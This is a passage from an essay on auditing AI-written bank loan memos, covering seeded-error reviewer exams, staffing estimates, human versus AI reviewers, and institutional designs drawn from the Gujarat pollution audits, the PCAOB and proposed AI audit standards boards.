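
n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 33

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots reflect how much luck affects each reviewer's score. The divisor is the difference the exam has to detect, so a smaller difference requires a much longer exam.

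On an exam with 33 errors and a pass mark of 25, an exact calculation gives the weaker reviewer a 4.4% chance of passing and the stronger one an 80% chance. With ten errors and a pass mark of eight, 17% of the weaker reviewers would pass and 32% of the stronger ones would fail, which supports Nagy's complaint about ten slides.

One in five good reviewers still fails the longer exam through bad luck. Allowing one retest reduces this to about 4% but lets about 9% of the weaker reviewers pass. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally hard to find and that finding one does not help a reviewer find the next. Comparing two reviewers with each other instead of with a fixed standard requires about 64 errors per reviewer.

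The exam also needs sound arguments, to measure false alarms. With 30 sound arguments and a limit of four false alarms, 82% of candidates with a 10% false alarm rate would pass, compared with 3% of those with a 30% rate. Candidates should not know how many memos are flawed. In a 2023 firearms test, none of the four bullets in question came from the gun that fired the sample, but some examiners assumed that at least one must match. False matches made up 19.2% of the answers, excluding one easy comparison.

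### Planted errors and natural ones

Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of such tests. Scurich and Albright report that the head of a major test provider admitted to commercial pressure to make the tests easier. A firm that sells exams to reasoning auditors could face the same pressure from its customers.

Planted errors can also look wrong in ways that natural ones don't. Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some planted guns lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one. They rated 34% of the planted images as artificial or unrealistic in some way. In a naturally flawed memo, the rest of the text is consistent with the mistake. But if an examiner deletes a sentence about the supermarket contract from a finished memo, a later paragraph may still refer to it, and a candidate could find the gap from that reference.

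A better method is to remove the contract from the file before the AI system writes the memo, then put it back before the reviewer starts. This produces a coherent memo with a real omission. The bank could also reuse natural errors that were discovered after a default or in a second review. That collection would favour errors that somebody managed to find, so high scores might still overstate the reviewer's skill.

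People may work differently when they know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* relays anecdotes about laboratories that stopped other work to concentrate on their test samples. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* how the forensic laboratory in Houston hides test cases among real ones for this reason. A bank could do the same with loan memos, provided somebody removes the fake loans before the bank pays them out.

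### How many reviewers a bank would need

In the earlier example, ten validators had four hours for each of 4,000 memos, but a proper review would probably take longer. If a 40-page memo has 20,000 words and a careful reader manages 200 words a minute, reading the memo would take an hour and 40 minutes. Reading the important parts of the file would take another five hours. Tracing 20 central claims at ten minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes. Rerunning the system with changed inputs and writing the opinion would take an hour each, for a total of 12 hours.

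At 1,600 working hours per person, reviewing every memo would take 48,000 hours a year, or 30 reviewers. Sampling by risk could look like this:

| Loans | Share of money lent | Review | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 largest or riskiest | 50% | All, 12 hours each | 4,800 |
| 1,200 in the middle | 35% | All, 3 hours each | 3,600 |
| 2,400 others | 15% | A random tenth, 12 hours each | 2,880 |

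This takes 11,280 hours, or about seven reviewers. In the three-hour check, reviewers would skip most of the memo and look for the most likely gaps, such as whether the largest customers' contracts expire soon. Testing each reviewer on 33 seeded errors a year, in memos that get this short check, would take 99 hours per person and add about half a reviewer's workload in total.

To compare the two plans, suppose that 10% of memos in every group have a serious omission, and that reviewers find 60% of these in a full review and 40% in a short one. Reviewing everything would catch 240 of the 400 flawed memos, and sampling would catch only about 86. But those 86 would cover about 45% of the money lent on flawed memos, compared with 60% if everything were reviewed, and sampling would take less than a quarter of the work. All these figures are assumptions, and a bank that mostly makes loans of similar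 size would gain much less from sampling.

Reviewers find few flawed memos in the random tenth, about 14 in a sample of 240. Pap smear laboratories must similarly re-screen 10% of normal slides, and a pathologist told the advisory committee that this is not the best way to find missed cases, because abnormal slides are so rare. A random sample is more useful for estimating how many errors remain. If reviewers catch 60% of flaws, as measured with seeded errors, the true number of flawed memos is about 23, or roughly 10% of the sample. If the seeded errors were too easy and reviewers caught 90% of them, the bank would estimate only 6.5%.

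### People, a new qualification or machines

Retraining lenders, actuaries and validators is the quickest way to get auditors who know the subject. An experienced lender can probably learn to rerun an AI system with one document removed much sooner than an AI evaluator can learn to lend. Some employers have started retraining staff. The accounting firm EY tries out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients, partly so that staff who don't develop AI see how others build it. But long experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, and a bank that retrains its best lenders has fewer people to make loans.

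A new qualification would suit the combination of skills that no existing occupation teaches, and would give auditors a reputation that does not depend on one employer. At the ICAEW event, Dan Howl suggested that the specialists could join a single "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance", though he did not think it the only answer. But nobody yet knows what to teach. No experiment has shown that a course makes people better at finding missing premises, and existing certificates mostly test other things. It would make sense to start with a seeded-error exam open to anyone, and to design courses once the results show which candidates do well.

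The case for leaving most of the work to AI is strong. AI reviewers given a list of error types found twice the share of omissions that Park's human readers did, and those models are now old. An AI system can read the whole file for every loan. By the earlier estimate, people would need about 2,100 hours a year to check its flags, little more than one full-time job. If physicians working with AI do no better than the AI alone, using more people may mostly raise costs.

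But AI auditors have weaknesses that a bank could easily overlook. Chang and Geng found that their auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors in causal arguments, depending on which model wrote the arguments. About half of the detected errors remained after the models revised their answers, so somebody has to check the revisions too. The results also depended on which model did the scoring. Criticism of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers seemed to do more good than harm when GPT-4o scored its responses, but the result reversed when the stronger GPT-5.2 scored the same responses.

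An auditor may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. In the earlier example, a single AI reviewer missed 84 of 400 omissions. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would leave only about 18 undetected if its weaknesses were unrelated to the first's, but all 84 if they were identical. In the latter case, the bank would also become more confident because the two reviewers agreed.

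It is unclear how much the errors of today's models overlap. Chang and Geng found 51 questions that all five of their models kept getting wrong, with orderly reasoning that led to the same biased conclusions. This may reflect a shared blind spot, but chance alone could produce around 40 such cases, since the models got about half of the 1,000 questions wrong. A bank could measure the overlap by giving several AI reviewers the same seeded memos and counting the errors they all miss.

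Human reviewers who see only what the AI has flagged would not correct this. A test provider told the committee that in one year of the Pap smear test, pathologists agreed 90% of the time with the cytotechnologist who had screened the slide. Often both were right, but the committee also heard that pathologists may miss abnormal cells that the first screener has not marked. For now, the most defensible arrangement is to have AI read every memo and retrained professionals rule on its objections. The professionals should also review the largest loans and a random sample without seeing the AI's findings first.

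The hardest loss to measure is the work in which beginners learn. A bank with 30 reviewers can employ some who are still learning, but one with a single person checking flags cannot, and it will have nobody to replace that person. Beginners who check flags would learn to recognise an error that someone points out, which is easier than finding one in a memo that looks fine. They would see plenty of errors, since about 30% of flagged memos in the earlier example are flawed, compared with 10% of all memos. A bank could borrow the actuaries' practice of reviewed work by giving each trainee 50 unflagged memos a year and comparing the trainee's findings with the AI's. At 12 hours a memo, this would take 600 hours per trainee, and it would uncover some errors that the AI had missed.

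## The institutions the cases point to

A reviewer who has learned to find a missing contract may still keep quiet about it if the people who want the loan approved also decide whether to hire the reviewer again next year. JPMorgan, Equitable Life and the rating agencies all had arrangements that should have limited this pressure, but those arrangements were not enough. The cases differ in who paid the reviewers, what the reviewers could see, whether anyone had to listen to them and whether anyone checked their work afterwards.

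### Who appoints and pays

Before 2008, the rating agencies' errors mostly favoured the issuers who paid them, but optimism about house prices could explain part of that. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide stronger evidence, because researchers changed who paid some of the auditors and kept the existing arrangement for the rest.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The rules contained several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit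 of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
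- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and other particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

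Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better training or more honest staff cannot explain the difference.

The plants then polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, reports a 28% reduction. Most of this was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses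 to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and the people checking them would start to collude. The researchers estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and call both figures tentative.

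The bigger question for AI is whether the result carries over to arguments. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the smoke accurately with ordinary equipment, but many had a reason not to report what they found. A reviewer of the warehouse memo may want to find the gap and still miss it. A central pool would remove the reason to stay silent, but it would do little for a reviewer who never thought of the supermarket. Repeat checks are also harder for arguments, because two competent lenders can disagree about a loan, whereas two working instruments should give similar smoke readings.

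Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a plant. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, along with certification and a public register of auditors. They leave the fees, including who pays whom, to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

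For AI, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, businesses that use AI, and levies on the industry as other possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence.

### Access to evidence

More access generally made reviewers less trusting. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples, while one New York auditor passed hiring tools despite having hardly any data on race or sex. India's new rules let auditors on government assignments enter a plant, take samples and demand documents. The equivalent for the warehouse memo would be to let the auditor get the file directly from the bank's records rather than rely on a selection by the officer who submitted the memo.

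Access can also limit what auditors publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment show. As a partial remedy, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that any confidentiality agreements auditors have to sign should be public, so that readers know what an auditor is not free to say.

Equitable Life is the exception to the general pattern. Its senior actuaries had all the figures they needed and defended their own policy anyway.

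### The power to insist on changes

Andrew Soundy at Equitable Life and the NAIC's modelling team could identify problems but could not impose a remedy. Gujarat's plants cleaned up mainly where the regulator was likely to act. These cases support the American bank regulators' view that effective challenge requires influence as well as skill.

The JPMorgan case complicates the argument, because the power of the bank's model reviewers to withhold approval gave traders who urgently needed it a reason to pressure them. METR has no veto over Anthropic's models, yet it has published blunter criticism than many reviewers with formal authority have put in writing.

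A bank could try something in between. The auditor could not block a loan, but whoever approved it over an objection would have to answer the objection in writing, and bank supervisors could read the answers later. Somebody could check a reply such as "The supermarket has renewed with this company four times." This would work only if supervisors read the answers.

### A standards body

The rating agencies did not always follow their own published methods, so a standard is worth little unless someone checks that people apply it. Illinois does not yet have a standard, so nobody can check whether auditors there follow one.

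Manheim and colleagues argue that a one-off standard would not solve this, because it would soon be out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, then the ability to interpret images, then the ability to create them. An audit standard written for the first version would not have covered most of what the later ones could do. They therefore want a permanent board to keep revising the standards, with AI companies, auditors, regulators and the public taking part. The body that writes American accounting standards already issues guidance when new kinds of transactions appear.

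Manheim and colleagues would have the board rely more on principles than on fixed rules. A rule might require auditors to compare every figure in a loan memo with the file, while a principle might require them to look for facts in the file that would change the recommendation and to explain how they looked. The principle would still make sense after the AI system changed. They also warn that companies tend to move as close as they can to any numerical limit. Gujarat's auditors did the same on paper by reporting readings just under the legal maximum.

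The argument rests mostly on comparisons with accounting, aviation, medicines and nuclear power. No experiment has tested whether a standards board makes AI audits more accurate. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not by itself prevent *capture*, in which an industry gains control of the people meant to oversee it. They also leave the board's funding and governance to a coalition that would include AI companies.

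British actuaries once wrote weak standards for themselves, which shows why those details matter. Mathematicians wrote a sound formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without a regulator, but they had no money at stake in the wording, and people writing a standard for loan memos usually would.

### Inspecting the auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and also sold the company consulting services. American accountants had largely overseen themselves until then. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three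 former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay their own auditors.

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support the opinion. Inspectors check whether the evidence justified the conclusion, so an audit can be found deficient even if the accounts were correct. This makes their work the nearest large-scale precedent for a check on reasoning auditors.

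Across all inspected firms, this deficiency rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The four largest firms had lower rates of 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, and their rate fell to 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

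These rates do not represent all audits, because inspectors choose most files for their risk and only some at random. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits. Of the 200 risky ones, 20% are deficient, and of the 800 ordinary ones, 5% are, which makes 8% overall. Inspectors who pick 50 risky files and 14 ordinary ones would expect a deficiency rate of about 17%. If they picked 20 risky files and 44 ordinary ones the following year, they would expect about 10%, even though the firm's work had not changed.

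The drop in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce a fall this large about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The board published a study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but not this one. The four reports were also dated across nine weeks, while the previous year's all carried the same date. The post suggests that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The law keeps such challenges secret. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, credits the firms with real progress.

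The PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate took that provision out. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Inspections continue, and not all of them are lenient. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. That figure does not settle whether inspections are too lenient, since the suspicion concerns the largest and most influential audit firms.

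An inspectorate for reasoning auditors could make its results easier to trust by publishing the deficiency rate for randomly chosen files separately from the rate for risky ones. It could also give its inspectors a few files that earlier inspectors had faulted, with the old findings removed. If the new inspectors passed those files, a fall in the deficiency rate would probably be due more to lenient inspection than to better auditing.

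Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They suggest that it assign a second auditor to repeat some audits with the same access, and that someone measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Low agreement would show that a client's result depended heavily on which auditor it got, though high agreement would not prove that the auditors were right.

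### Discipline and liability

The cases conflict on whether personal responsibility improves the work. Roy Ranson's signature did not protect Equitable Life's customers, but Brundage and colleagues cite research on company audits in which results improved once lead auditors had to sign their reports. Gujarat could strike off dishonest auditors under both systems, but false reports became rare only when other people repeated the readings.

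A disciplinary board would do better to punish auditors who skip steps or hide what they found, and to retrain or remove those who score badly on seeded errors. If it punished every missed error instead, it would soon have no auditors left. At 12 hours per memo, a full-time auditor reads about 133 memos a year. If 10% of those have a serious omission and the auditor finds 60% of the omissions, the auditor misses about five a year.

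Lawsuits by people who lost money would give auditors another reason to be careful. They could also lead auditors to write opinions so narrow that nobody could use them, and the smallest firms might not be able to afford insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, but no such practice exists yet for auditing arguments.

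### Publishing findings and errors

Publication improved accuracy most when outsiders could redo the work, as they did with the Riemann proof and New York's bias audits. Outsiders can't redo the NAIC team's work because its reports are confidential.

But a duty to publish can also discourage people from looking for bad news or from admitting that the duty applies to them, as may have happened with employers in New York. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), New York's law also gives auditors reason to meet only its minimum independence rules. The result can be "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from the harm it was supposed to prevent.

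Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report a failure even if the company fixes it during the audit. If the bank adds the supermarket contract to the memo after the auditor complains, the corrected memo may be fine, but the system that left the contract out is still writing other memos.

### Four ways to organise the work

The proposals for AI combine these elements differently. Applied to the warehouse memo, they would look roughly like this:

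| Design | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectorate | A government agency | Taxpayers, or a levy on banks | Legislators and courts |
| Licensed private auditors under a standards board | The bank, or a random draw | The bank, or a central pool | The board's inspectors |
| Competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) | The bank, from an approved list | The bank | The agency that approved the IVO |
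| In-house challenge | The bank | The bank | Bank supervisors |

A *public inspectorate* would free reviewers from the need to please clients. Its staff would also see memos from many banks, so they could notice if one supplier's system kept overlooking expiring contracts. Its main weakness is its dependence on the government of the day. A change of administration led to the replacement of most of the PCAOB's board, even though the PCAOB is not a government agency. British regulators had the power to question Equitable Life but largely failed to use it. An inspectorate would also struggle to recruit. By the earlier estimate, one large bank needs about seven reviewers even with sampling, so 100 such banks would need about 700. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI, and probably few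 of them know much about lending.

*Licensed private auditors* could grow in number as demand grew, and a standards board could change their methods without a new law. If auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, this design could reproduce most of what worked in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in complex fields need time to learn a client's books, so multi-year assignments might suit banks better than annual ones.

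The largest audit firms and AI companies could dominate the board, since they can spare the most experts for its committees. They might then write standards that only large firms can afford to meet. Small clients would also pay more for each decision audited. Suppose an outside audit takes 400 hours to learn a bank's systems and another three hours per loan, at $150 an hour. A bank that makes 4,000 loans a year would pay $465 per loan, and one that makes 50 would pay $1,650. A levy based on how much each bank lends would spread the cost more evenly, though large banks would probably object to paying for their small competitors.

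*Competing IVOs* make most sense while nobody knows the best method. One organisation might rerun the AI system with documents removed, another might have lenders write their own recommendations first, and clients could move to whichever found more errors. This works only if clients want to find errors. A bank that mainly wants a clean report could instead choose the most lenient IVO, as issuers did with rating agencies. Competition could reward the better IVOs only if they all took the same seeded tests and published their detection and false alarm rates. A shortage of auditors would make shopping around harder at first, but each IVO would then depend on a few clients for most of its income.

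*In-house challenge* is the only one of the four that could plausibly reach every memo before the bank lends the money. The reviewers already have the file, know the business and can talk to the loan officer the same afternoon. But they also work for the people whose decisions they question. Bank supervisors are supposed to compensate for this conflict of interest, but the current American guidance on models is not enforceable and excludes AI that writes text. A small bank may have no independent reviewer, because the only other person who understands warehouse loans arranged the deal.

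These designs can be combined, with in-house staff reviewing the memos and an outside body with its own funding repeating a random sample of the reviews. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the outside body would repeat 800 of the large bank's 4,000 reviews, which would take 9,600 hours at 12 hours each. Repeating 2% would take only 960 hours, but about eight of those 80 memos would have a serious omission, too few to judge the bank's reviewers. If 50 banks took part, the outside body would see about 400 flawed memos a year, enough to measure reviewers' performance across the industry. It would then need seeded errors only to compare one bank with another.

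### A register of arguments that failed

An incident register would record cases in which an auditor approved an AI-written argument whose conclusion later proved wrong. Each entry could contain the argument's main steps, the assumptions it depended on, the auditor's opinion, what went wrong and whether anything in the original file had pointed to the problem. Manheim and colleagues suggest something similar, that a standards board might act as a clearinghouse for audit results. They also observe that when a company keeps a failure private, others cannot learn which remedies worked.

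The register would partly make up for the lack of outcomes analysis. A bank that loses money on one warehouse loan can attribute the loss to bad luck. If 30 banks each report a borrower that lost its largest customer soon after an auditor approved the loan, the auditors share a blind spot. The standards board could then change its guidance, and examiners could use the cases as natural errors in their tests.

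Failures alone can mislead, however, because some well-argued loans default. Suppose the register holds 100 failed loans, and the memos for 30 of them left out an expiring contract. The omission probably matters if it appears in the memos for only ten of 100 similar loans that borrowers repaid, but finding it in 28 would be little evidence that it does. The people who compare the files should not know which loans failed, since almost any gap looks obvious to someone who knows the outcome.

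Banks would also have reasons not to report. An entry could help a customer or investor sue, and the details might identify the borrower even without a name. Banks would therefore mostly report minor failures to a voluntary register. Lawmakers could require reports and limit their use in court, though this would disadvantage some people with a genuine claim. Manheim and colleagues consider it a warning sign if a company has recorded no safety failures of its own before an audit, and supervisors could treat a large bank with no entries the same way.

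The register would be slow for ten-year loans. By the time the warehouse company defaulted, the bank would have replaced the system that wrote the memo several times. Banks could shorten the wait by also reporting early trouble, such as the loss of a customer that the memo didn't mention. In medicine and law, where a wrong diagnosis or an invented precedent may be discovered within weeks, a register could become useful much sooner.
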